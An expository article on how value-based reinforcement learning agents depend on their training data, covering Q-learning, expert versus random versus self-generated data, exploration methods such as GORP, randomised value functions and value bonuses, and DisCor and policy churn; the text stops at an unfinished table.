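# Expert demonstrations, random exploration and an agent's own experience as training data for value-based agents

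## What does a value-based agent learn, and where can its training data come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards to make a series of decisions. Value-based agents, one large family within it, estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring and usually take the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such agents on seven Atari games from raw screen images and the score, using the same network design and learning algorithm for every game. The agents beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

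The agent learns its estimates from records of which action was taken in which situation and what followed. These records can come from a human expert, a program that acts at random, or the agent itself while it is still learning. Each source visits different situations and tries different actions in them, and the agent's estimates are reliable only where it has relevant data. This explains much of why the choice of source affects how much data an agent needs and how it behaves once in use.

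### States, rewards and the Q-function

At every step the agent is in some state, a description of the situation complete enough to determine the likely results of each action. The agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a next state. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one episode, and the return is the total reward from a given step to the episode's end. Many methods multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 received 15 steps ahead, which counts for 0.86 when γ = 0.99. If the horizon is fixed and known, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum.

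A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Every policy π has a Q-function:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on

Q-values therefore depend on who plays the rest of the game. A queen sacrifice in chess may have a high value if a grandmaster makes the remaining moves and a low one if a beginner does. The optimal Q-function, Q\*, assumes the best possible play after the first action.

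The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so an agent that knows Q\* exactly can act optimally by following it. When the estimates are imperfect, the agent's choices depend on how they rank the actions within each state. An agent can therefore act optimally even if every estimate is wrong, while a small error in one state can lead it to choose a suboptimal action there.

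### How Q-learning updates an estimate

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q\* from experience, without a model of how the environment works. Its raw material is the transition: a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r, and the next state s′. After each transition the agent adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, s′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r.

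Only the reward in that target is observed. The rest is the agent's current estimate of the next state's value, and using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, is to wait until the episode ends and use the observed return. This avoids relying on estimates, but it needs complete episodes, and returns vary a good deal between episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning* traces bootstrapping through a grid world with three ordinary states in a line. Leaving the last state in the right direction gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and all estimates start at zero. After the first episode, only the last state has a non-zero value, 1. After the second, the middle state has 0.9, and after the third, the first state has 0.81. Each of these earlier values is the next state's estimate multiplied by 0.9, so an error in a later estimate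 would have spread back to the first state in the same way.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair, the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, and the data include every action in every state infinitely often. They conceded that the last condition may look strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one in their setting. Their result also holds for problems without discounting if the agent is certain to reach an end state eventually.

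The theorem allows one transition to end in a given state and the next to begin in a different one. A value-based agent can therefore learn from experience that has been stored, shuffled or collected by another agent, if there is enough of it for the relevant states and actions.

Atari games have far too many states for a table, so Mnih and colleagues used a neural network that takes in recent screens and outputs a value for each action. Because a network generalises, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, including states the agent has never visited, and the convergence proof for tables no longer applies. The targets also change during training because they depend on the network's own weights, whereas the labels in ordinary supervised learning stay fixed.

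The agent built by Mnih and colleagues kept its latest million transitions in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and trained on random samples from it. Each transition could then be used in many updates, and random sampling avoided training on runs of consecutive frames, which are very similar. The buffer also weakened a feedback loop between the agent's choices and its training data. If moving left currently looks best, an agent that learns only from its latest steps collects data mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it then comes to prefer moving right, its data shift to the right-hand side. Mnih and colleagues warned that such loops could trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge, and they included older experience in training to make these shifts less abrupt.

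### On-policy, off-policy and offline

The behaviour policy is the policy that acted in the environment to produce the training data. Data are on-policy when the behaviour policy is the one being trained, or a recent version of it. The Atari experiments used an ε-greedy behaviour policy, which took a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so the agent began by acting entirely at random and ended up mostly following its own estimates.

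Confusingly, "on-policy" and "off-policy" also describe algorithms. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy because it builds its target from the action the agent will actually take next, so it learns the Q-function of the policy it is running, including exploratory moves. Q-learning uses the maximum Q-value over next actions, whatever the agent does next. It is off-policy because it estimates the value of greedy behaviour even when another policy gathers the data, and it remains off-policy when trained on fresh data from the current policy.

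Data can be more or less off-policy. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measures this by the age, in training updates, of the oldest policy that contributed data to the replay buffer. With the standard Atari settings (a buffer of a million transitions and one update for every four actions), that policy is 250,000 updates old. Enlarging the buffer normally widens the range of states and actions it contains, but also lets in older data.

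Fedus and colleagues separated the effects of buffer size and data age on 14 Atari games with Rainbow, an improved descendant of the 2013 agent. With the age limit held at 250,000 updates, a buffer ten times larger raised the median score by 18.3% over the baseline. With the buffer held at a million transitions, cutting the age limit tenfold raised it by 16.9%. But with the largest buffer, fresher data hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where rewards are rare and hard to find. A simpler agent, much closer to the 2013 design, gained almost nothing from the larger buffer. The study used only three random seeds per game, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

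In offline learning, the extreme case, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and takes no further action in the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest version as ordinary Q-learning with the buffer filled in advance and the number of new steps set to zero. One of their examples is medical treatment, where hospitals have records of what doctors did and how patients fared, but letting a partly trained policy experiment on patients would be unacceptable.

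### Where the data lie, and where the policy goes

The state distribution of a policy describes how often the policy visits each state when it acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as an average over the steps of an episode. In the notation used here:

d_π(s) = (1/H) × the sum, over steps t = 1 to H, of the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when π acts

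Two policies that disagree in a single early state can have very different distributions, because everything after the disagreement may differ.

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the learned policy will need. This is a weaker requirement than Watkins and Dayan's condition, since a good policy may never go near most of the states in a large problem. A record of good behaviour may still not be enough, because a greedy choice compares the estimates of all the actions in a state, and the agent needs some basis for rejecting the bad ones. If the data rarely or never contain an action, the network still outputs a value for it, and the error in that value is called extrapolation error.

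An agent that can still act can try to fill such gaps, but an offline learner cannot. Levine and colleagues point out that if the dataset never shows the high-reward parts of a problem, the learner may be unable to discover them. They also wrote in 2020 that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy from any offline algorithm. Coverage is a useful idea, but it is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test for datasets.

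Even a training set with good coverage can differ from what the agent meets in deployment, for two reasons. Policy-induced shift occurs when the learned policy acts differently from the behaviour policy and so reaches different states, even if the environment stays the same. Some of this shift is deliberate, since a policy must do something the data do not show in order to improve on them. Environment shift occurs when the environment itself changes, such as through new rules, new surroundings or a worn-out motor. *Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, and gives randomly generated video-game levels as an example of the latter. More practice on the training levels can correct policy-induced shift without reducing environment shift, so an agent that has explored those levels thoroughly may still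 fail on a new one.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

A training method involves three separate choices: who visits the states in the data, who supplies the action that the learner should come to prefer, and whether the learner fits an action or a value. Descriptions of training methods often conflate these choices, and four standard methods combine them differently.

| Method | Who visits the states | Who supplies the action to be learned | What the learner fits |
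|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | The expert | An action |
| Q-learning | The agent, with some exploration | The agent's own estimates, through the maximum | A value |
| Offline Q-learning | Any behaviour policy, before training begins | The agent's own estimates, through the maximum | A value |
| DAgger | The learner, often with the expert acting at first | The expert | An action |

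Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the expert's action from the state, on the expert's own trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode). Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which also uses the expert's labels but collects them in states that the learner has reached. This requires an interactive expert, who can give the right action for those states. Neither method is value-based, but comparing them isolates the effect of the state distribution, because the expert provides the labels in both and the only change is whether the expert or the learner reaches the states.

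*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two choices in the same way when comparing training methods for language-model agents. In one version of the paper's own method, a weighted coin flip at every turn decides whether the student model or a stronger teacher model acts, and the teacher provides the label either way.

Real systems do not always fit into one cell. *PredActor* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot with a DAgger-style method. The student policy's own runs supply the starting points, but the states that follow come from a teacher policy, which acts out a stretch of movement from each point for the student to learn from.

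Action targets and value targets both have drawbacks. An action target requires no rewards, but it trains the learner to imitate whoever supplied the action. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with fixed datasets, cloning keeps a policy close to the data but often cannot beat the policy that produced them, while standard off-policy value learning can fail catastrophically because its estimates are badly wrong outside the data. Even a cloned policy can drift from the data, because its small errors can compound over a long episode. A value target makes it possible to improve on the behaviour policy, which produced the data. If the data contain a poor action and a better one in the same state, along with what followed each, the learner can learn to prefer the better one even if the behaviour policy seldom took it.

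### A corridor with ten states

A small invented problem makes these differences easy to check by hand. Ten states stand in a row, and every episode starts in the first. In each state the agent has two actions:

- "Forward" moves the agent to the next state and pays nothing, except in the tenth state, where it pays 1 and ends the episode.
- "Exit" ends the episode at once and pays 0.1.

The environment is deterministic, rewards are undiscounted, and an episode lasts ten decisions unless the agent exits early. Because delay doesn't reduce the reward at the far end, the optimal value of "forward" is 1 in every state and the optimal value of "exit" is 0.1. The best policy is to go forward ten times.

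An optimal expert chooses "forward" in every state. Each episode contains ten transitions, one from each state, and has a return of 1. The expert's state distribution therefore puts a tenth of its weight on each state. The data cover every state but only ten of the twenty possible state-action pairs, because "exit" never appears. More demonstrations would not increase this coverage, since they would all be identical.

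## How far does random exploration take a value-based agent?

The expert's data from the corridor never contain the action "exit". An agent that acts at random needs no expert to collect examples of it, and does so quickly because it tries both actions equally often. Given unlimited time, it would try every action in every state it can reach. The time this takes varies enormously from one problem to another.

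### One rewarding sequence among many

Suppose each state offers A actions, an episode lasts H decisions, and exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are A^H possible sequences, so an agent that picks actions at random needs A^H episodes on average to find the rewarded one.

In the worst case, more sophisticated methods do little better than random exploration. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures how many steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of returning an optimal policy. It proves that about H × A^H / 2 steps are enough for any deterministic problem with horizon H and A actions, and that every algorithm needs almost exactly that many on some such problem.

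Such problems must have a vast number of states. R-MAX, an older algorithm that seeks out actions it has not tried, needs at most S × A × H steps in a deterministic problem with S states, which is 200 steps for the corridor. Random exploration can take exponentially long even when there are few states.

In the corridor, a random agent reaches state k with probability 2^-(k−1). One episode in 512 reaches the tenth state, and one in 1,024 yields the reward of 1. About half of the agent's transitions come from the first state and one in a thousand from the tenth. After 1,000 episodes, the data would contain roughly 500 exits from the first state and, on average, a single "forward" from the tenth.

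Tabular Q-learning can succeed after random exploration reaches the reward in just one episode. Once the rewarding transition is in the replay buffer, bootstrapping carries its value back to the first state, and the greedy policy becomes optimal. Most of the training time passes before that episode occurs.

### When random play ranks the actions correctly

Many practical agents succeed even though they explore largely at random. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments made from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles. They enumerated every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate exactly the Q-functions that researchers normally have to estimate.

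In about two-thirds of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is optimal. That is, the actions that are best if all later moves are random are also best for an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues compared where this property holds with where PPO succeeds. PPO is a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a Q-function. It had five million steps to find an optimal policy in each environment.

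| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. In the 15 environments without it that PPO solved, a few steps of lookahead on the random policy's Q-function were also enough to find an optimal policy.

In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved that acting greedily on a random policy's Q-values is optimal in deterministic problems where different action sequences never lead to the same state and the only reward is a fixed one for success at the end. In these problems, the random policy's Q-value is proportional to the chance that random play will succeed from that point. It is zero only if success is no longer possible, so a greedy agent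 never chooses an action that rules out success when another action could still lead to it. They applied the idea to language models that solve mathematical problems, starting from pre-trained models instead of random text. Their proof assumes exact Q-values, but estimating those values from random episodes may still take a very long time.

The corridor also has this property, although it falls outside this class because "exit" pays too. It loses the property if "exit" pays 0.1 in the first state and nothing anywhere else. Going forward ten times is still the best policy, but, as with the queen sacrifice, the best first move has a low value under random play. The value of "forward" in the first state falls to 1/512, or about 0.002, so a greedy agent would exit at once.

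### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the property into a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses the actions of an episode one at a time, from first to last. Two numbers control it: k, the number of steps it searches exhaustively, and m, the number of random trials (rollouts) for each option. For each decision, GORP does the following:

1. It replays the actions it has already chosen, which in a deterministic environment always lead to the same state.
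2. From there it tries every possible sequence of k actions and then acts at random until the episode ends. It does this m times for each sequence.
3. It averages the m returns for each sequence, keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and moves on to the next decision.

With k = 1, this amounts to estimating the random policy's Q-function and acting greedily on it. A larger k helps when the random policy's Q-values rank the immediate actions wrongly. In the altered corridor, k must be at least 7, so that no more than three "forward" moves are left to chance.

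GORP uses H² × A^k × m steps in total. The effective horizon, written here as H_eff, folds k and m into a single number:

H_eff = the smallest value, over all k, of k + log_A(m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. GORP then needs H² × A^H_eff steps, which is exponential in the effective horizon rather than the full one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives a bound of about 10^25 steps for that problem, but PPO and DQN, the deep Q-learning agent that grew out of Mnih and colleagues' work on Atari, each solved it in under 1.5 million.

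Delayed rewards do not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If every correct action adds one point and the agent receives all its points at the end, it can still tell from random rollouts which first action leads to a higher total. But if only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward, nearly every rollout returns zero, and the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon.

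The corridor is close to that second case. In the first state, "exit" always returns 0.1. After "forward", a random rollout returns 1 if the next nine moves are all "forward", which has probability 1/512, and 0.1 otherwise. The true value of "forward" under random play is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/512, or about 0.1018, so the exact Q-function correctly ranks it above "exit". But until a rollout reaches the far end, the sample averages for the two actions are identical.

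With k = 1, and counting ties as mistakes, GORP needs about 480 rollouts per action for an even chance of getting all ten decisions right. That is about 9,600 episodes, roughly nine times as many as a random agent needs on average to find the reward. Even with the best choice of k, the effective horizon is 9 out of a possible 10. PPO failed in 24 environments despite the property, and similarly small differences in value may explain some of those failures.

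GORP did surprisingly well across BRIDGE's 155 environments. In more than half of them, it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, although DQN solved 117 within five million steps. The number of steps predicted by the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number DQN actually needed and 0.81 with the number PPO needed. The correlation between DQN's and PPO's step counts was 0.77.

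A rival prediction used the number of random episodes needed to try every action in every state at least once. Its correlations were only 0.27 for DQN and 0.35 for PPO, and it was typically wrong by a factor of several million. These agents evidently needed far less than the full coverage that Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires. They could succeed as long as random play gave them a usable signal about which actions were better.

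### Adding chance to the environment

GORP needs to return to exactly the same state, which is often impossible when the results of actions vary. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. Its algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), follows the policy learned so far up to a given step and then acts at random. It trains the network to predict the returns of this random play from the states it reached. It then applies up to a few rounds of bootstrapping, in place of GORP's exhaustive search, and makes the policy greedy at that step.

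To test it, Laidlaw and colleagues added "sticky actions" to BRIDGE. At each step, the environment had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. This comparison somewhat favors SQIRL, because they searched for the best k and m in each environment separately. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical competitor.

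The evidence for long tasks is indirect. BRIDGE episodes last only 10 to 200 steps, in some cases because longer ones would have produced too many states to enumerate, and nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a full-length Atari game by enumerating its states. In deterministic versions of seven full games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more. In six standard games, SQIRL beat both in three and lost to both in two. These results suggest that the pattern extends to longer episodes, but they can't show how often.

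Sticky actions also add only fairly mild randomness, and all the environments have a small set of discrete actions, whereas most robots do not. The effective horizon ignores generalisation between similar states. PPO and DQN do not keep acting at random, because as they improve, their policies increasingly determine what data they see. The correlations make it plausible, but do not prove, that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reasons as GORP and SQIRL.

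### DeepSea, a problem built to defeat random exploration

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a problem now known as DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. It has two actions, and the one that moves it right differs from cell to cell in a way the agent does not know in advance. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the agent can reach it only by going right at every step. Each move to the right also gives a reward of −0.01/N. Many later versions leave out the bomb.

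In a grid of N rows, a random agent reaches the chest with probability 2^-N per episode, so a 50-row grid takes about 10^15 episodes on average. A purely greedy agent does even worse, because it learns the penalty for moving right before it has any evidence of the chest, and so learns to avoid that move. The usual compromise, ε-greedy behaviour, still needs on the order of 2^N episodes, as *Delightful Exploration* (2026) also notes.

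The problem is easy for an agent that explores with a plan. Osband and colleagues point out that if the agent goes right whenever it knows how to, and guesses otherwise, it learns the correct action in at least one more cell on the diagonal every episode, so it reaches the chest within N episodes. They call this deep exploration, which means accepting a small penalty now to reach a place where there is something to learn several steps later.

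Starting with estimates that are too high can produce this behaviour. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the corridor begins with every table entry at 2 and uses a learning rate of 1. Trying "exit" in any state cuts that estimate to 0.1, while the estimate for "forward" stays high because the next state's estimate is still 2. The agent takes each exit at most once, so it reaches the far end by the eleventh episode. This method is less reliable with a neural network, because training on familiar states can also lower the estimates for states the agent has never seen.

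### Randomised value functions

Osband and colleagues proposed a different method, in which the agent draws a random Q-function before each episode from those that are plausible given its data, then acts greedily on it until the episode ends. The draws are similar where data are plentiful but differ widely elsewhere, and some will assign a high value to a route the agent has never finished. The agent keeps the same draw for the whole episode because a new draw at every step would break up the long runs of consistent choices that DeepSea requires. About half of the draws in DeepSea imply that there is treasure, so the agent can be expected to learn the optimal policy within 2N episodes.

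Deep-learning versions usually train several networks and choose one at random for each episode. In a leading variant of Bootstrapped DQN, each network's output is added to the output of its own fixed random network, which keeps the estimates different where there are no data. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) achieves a similar effect with one network. Before each episode, the method trains the network on real transitions and 50 invented ones with random rewards between 0 and 1, then freezes it until the episode ends.

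On a DeepSea grid of 20 rows, this agent settled on the optimal policy after about 600 episodes on average and succeeded in all ten runs. The version with 20 networks took about 5,200 episodes, and standard DQN failed in every run of 10,000 episodes. On a grid of 50 rows, Vashishtha's agent needed about 1,925 episodes. When Vashishtha removed the invented transitions, the agent never found the reward on the 20-row grid, which indicates that the optimism came from them. But the invented transitions rely on some outside knowledge, because the method draws their states from a complete list of grid cells and their rewards from the correct range. A task with camera images would have no such list.

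### Value bonuses and recent coverage results

Many other methods pay the agent a reward bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that this works only in retrospect, since the agent has to reach a state before it can receive the bonus. Their method adds a bonus to the value estimate itself, so the agent chooses the action with the highest

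Q(s, a) + c × b(s, a)

where b is the bonus and c sets its weight. To calculate b, they create one or more fixed random functions, f, and train a separate network to predict each one by bootstrapping. The training uses an artificial reward, f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′), where a′ is the greedy action in the next state. With this reward, f is exactly the Q-function that the network should learn, because all the later terms cancel out. The network's error is therefore known everywhere, even for actions the agent has never taken, and b is the largest error across the set. It is high for unfamiliar actions and, in their experiments, shrank to zero with experience.

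Wahab and colleagues tested how much of DeepSea their agent would visit with the rewards removed. On a grid of 50 rows, it visited all 1,275 reachable states within 10,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN fully covered grids of 30 and 35 rows but no larger ones. Random network distillation (RND), a common reward-bonus method, found few new states after the early episodes. State coverage here is the share of states visited at least once, so it counts useless states the same as those a good policy needs.

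Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, ran a similar test on DeepSea, a spiral maze and a simulated running robot called Cheetah. An agent that relied only on random variation in its actions explored little in any of them. RND helped on DeepSea and Cheetah but failed in the maze, while an ensemble method similar to Bootstrapped DQN did well in the maze but helped little on the other two. Their method, DEVOTE, trains a separate exploration policy to seek both reward and future novelty. DEVOTE matched the best alternative on DeepSea and beat every alternative in the maze and on Cheetah, although the researchers had used preliminary trials to tune one of its settings separately for each environment.

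The two studies rank RND and the ensemble approach in opposite orders, although both used the same 50-row grid and 10,000 episodes. They built the methods on different learning algorithms, and such details evidently matter as much as the principle behind the exploration. Results are also mixed on tasks with rewards. DEVOTE earned the highest return on two simulated robot tasks where an easy reward leads agents away from a more distant goal. On six Atari games, the value-bonus agent did consistently better than Bootstrapped DQN but was often level with RND, and none of the methods did well on Private Eye.

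## What happens when an agent learns only from its own greedy choices?

The exploration methods above make unfamiliar actions look attractive by adding something to the agent's estimates or rewards. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest also gathers data about its mistakes, but mostly about its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers the estimate. It passes over actions it underrates, so it gets no new data to raise those estimates.

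In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the first, helpful effect corrective feedback. It is easiest to see when an episode consists of a single decision. Suppose actions A, B and C always give rewards of 5, 4 and 1, but the agent's initial estimates are 3, 4 and 9. It tries C first and lowers that estimate to 1. It then tries B, gets 4 as expected, and chooses B from then on. One episode corrects the worst error, whereas a random agent would keep choosing C a third of the time. But the greedy agent never learns that A gives 5. Osband and colleagues point out that this can be a large loss, since the agent could use a discovery about A on every later visit.

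### The greedy agent in the corridor

The next example is a tabular Q-learning agent in the ten-state corridor, where "exit" gives a reward of 0.1 and going forward ten times gives a reward of 1. Every estimate starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the agent breaks ties at random. After each episode it replays its stored transitions until the estimates stop changing.

At first the two actions tie in every state, so the agent moves at random until it takes "exit" in some state k. Its estimate for "exit" in that state becomes 0.1, which is correct, while its estimate for "forward" stays at zero. In every later episode it walks to state k and exits, for a return of 0.1. It never tries "forward" there, so it collects no data on the states beyond k. Half of such agents exit in the first state and never reach the second.

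The agent escapes this only if it happens to reach the end in its first episode, which has a probability of 1/1,024. A random agent has the same chance in each episode, but it can keep trying. Without replay, a complete first run would teach the greedy agent only the value of the tenth state. It would then have to choose correctly by chance nine more times in the second episode, eight in the third and so on, so its chance of ending up with the optimal policy would be 2^-55.

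The greedy rule fails here because the initial estimates are too low. When every estimate started at 2, an agent following the same rule reached the far end by the eleventh episode.

### Adding occasional random actions

ε-greedy behaviour gives the agent repeated chances. When it chooses at random, it picks each of the A available actions with equal probability, so every action has a probability of at least ε/A. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the lower-valued one 5% of the time. No action disappears from the data in a state that the agent keeps reaching, but it may hardly ever reach the states that matter.

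Suppose the agent has already tried "exit" in all ten states. Its chance of a full run then depends on a small detail of the problem:

- Without discounting, "forward" in the first nine states also has an estimate of 0.1, because the agent can always exit one step later. The two actions tie, so it goes forward half the time, and only the tenth state requires an exploratory move. The probability of a full run is 0.5^9 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,240. That is ten times worse than for a random agent.
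- With γ = 0.99, exiting one step later is worth only 0.099, so "exit" wins in every state. A full run now takes ten exploratory moves in a row, with a probability of 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

The discount barely changes the problem. Going forward ten times is still the best policy, with a value of 0.91 from the first state, and a random agent is as likely to succeed as before. But the ε-greedy agent slightly prefers the familiar reward in every state, which makes it ten billion times slower than the random agent.

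Osband and colleagues also object that ε-greedy agents explore without regard to what they already know. In the corridor, the agent can learn everything about "exit" from a single try, but it keeps testing it when "forward" is the greedy choice. Most agents still explore this way, and Wahab and colleagues suggest that one reason is the effort of fitting directed exploration to an existing algorithm.

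### Cliff walking

Random actions also raise the question of whether an agent's value estimates should account for them. Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, compares an agent whose estimates do with one whose estimates don't. Each agent has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

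The first agent uses Q-learning, which ignores future random moves, and it learns the shortest route, a 13-move path along the cliff edge. While it is still exploring, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each cell beside the cliff, because one of the four actions leads over the edge. About one attempt in four ends in a fall. By a rough calculation, these falls lower the average return from −13 to about −50.

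The second agent uses SARSA, which takes random moves into account. By its estimates, a step along the edge loses about 2.5 more reward than a step elsewhere, or about 25 over the whole cliff. Going round by the top row takes only four extra moves, so SARSA learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. It earns more reward than Q-learning during training.

Both agents collect their own data and explore by the same rule, but they calculate their values under different assumptions about later moves. If a developer switches off exploration after training, the Q-learning agent has the better policy, with a return of −13 against −17 for SARSA's route along the top row. If the deployed agent keeps making random moves, SARSA's route is better. If ε shrinks gradually to zero during training, both agents learn the route along the edge.

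### When more visits do not correct an error

In the single-decision example, the agent corrected its estimate for C as soon as it tried C, because the training target was the true reward. In a longer task, Q-learning bootstraps, so the target depends on the agent's own estimate for the next state. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can break corrective feedback. If the next state's estimate is wrong, further visits to the current state only pull its estimate towards a wrong target. The agent has to correct the next state's estimate first, and it may rarely visit that state.

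They illustrate this with a tree of seven states, made up of a root, two branches and four leaves. Every episode starts at the root, and the agent receives rewards only at the leaves. It therefore updates the root in every episode but each leaf much less often, and many of its updates copy wrong leaf values upwards. With a separate table entry for every state, it would still learn the correct values eventually. But here the function approximator treats some states as alike, so a bad update in one can spoil a correct estimate in another. If the agent instead updates the leaves first and works up to the root, it needs only a few rounds.

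Kumar and colleagues also proved that, for a family of problems with 2^H states and two actions, Q-learning on the agent's own data can need on the order of γ^-H rounds of fitting to reach Q\*, if it gets there at all. This holds whether the data come from the latest policy or from a replay buffer of all past policies, even when the learner has every transition available and can represent Q\* almost perfectly. The bound is exponential in H, but its base, 1/γ, is usually close to 1. For H = 100, γ^-H is about 38,000 when γ = 0.9 but less than 3 when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore a concern mainly for tasks that are long relative to the discounting.

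The experiments are more direct evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Kumar and colleagues used small problems for which they could calculate Q\* exactly, and gave a neural network every transition so that exploration played no part. They weighted the transitions to imitate different sources of data. With the current policy's distribution, the error in the Q-function fell quickly but levelled off well above zero, although the network could represent Q\*. With a replay-buffer mixture, learning got stuck less often, but the error sometimes jumped even when the policy was already close to optimal. For long periods of one run, errors tended to grow in the states the policy visited most. When they trained on true values in a single-decision problem, errors in the most visited states shrank until learning converged.

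Their remedy, DisCor (short for distribution correction), keeps the agent's data but gives each transition a weight:

w(s, a) ∝ exp(−γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ)

Here a′ is the greedy action in the next state, Δ is an estimate of the error in its value, and τ controls how strongly the weights respond to that error. A second network learns Δ by adding the current fitting error to the discounted Δ of the next state. Transitions that end an episode get full weight because their targets contain no estimates, and reliable values can then spread back from them. Since Δ is a bootstrapped estimate, it can also be wrong. In the small problems, a version that used the true errors did somewhat better.

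The gains were largest on hard tasks. Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside its Q-function, and trained it on ten simulated robot-arm tasks at once. The success rate was 50% higher than with SAC alone, and after 500,000 steps the agent had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC alone. On standard simulated robots, which SAC already handles well, the benefit was small. DisCor usually beat DQN on Atari, but Kumar and colleagues tried only three games. Prioritised replay, a common method that concentrates on the transitions with the largest errors, did poorly on individual robot-arm tasks. That fits their explanation, since a large error may be due to a wrong target.

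DisCor can only reweight transitions an agent has already collected, so it would not help the greedy agent in the corridor, which has collected none that go forward from state k.

### Greedy policies that keep changing

The corridor agent repeats the same episode forever because an update to a table changes only one entry. An update to a neural network, however, can change the greedy action in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes in two agents playing 15 Atari games. One was DoubleDQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, and the other was R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

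A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run, that is about a million changes per state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure was about one. Most changes to the greedy action are not improvements, since they continue in about 5% of states per update even after performance has stopped rising.

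This churn changes the greedy policy every few steps, so an agent with ε = 0 still tries a variety of actions. To test whether this variety is useful exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN with and without random actions. They also compared choosing actions with the latest network and with a copy refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Using the copy removes most of the churn from the agent's behaviour.

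| | Latest network acts | Old copy acts |
|---|---|---|
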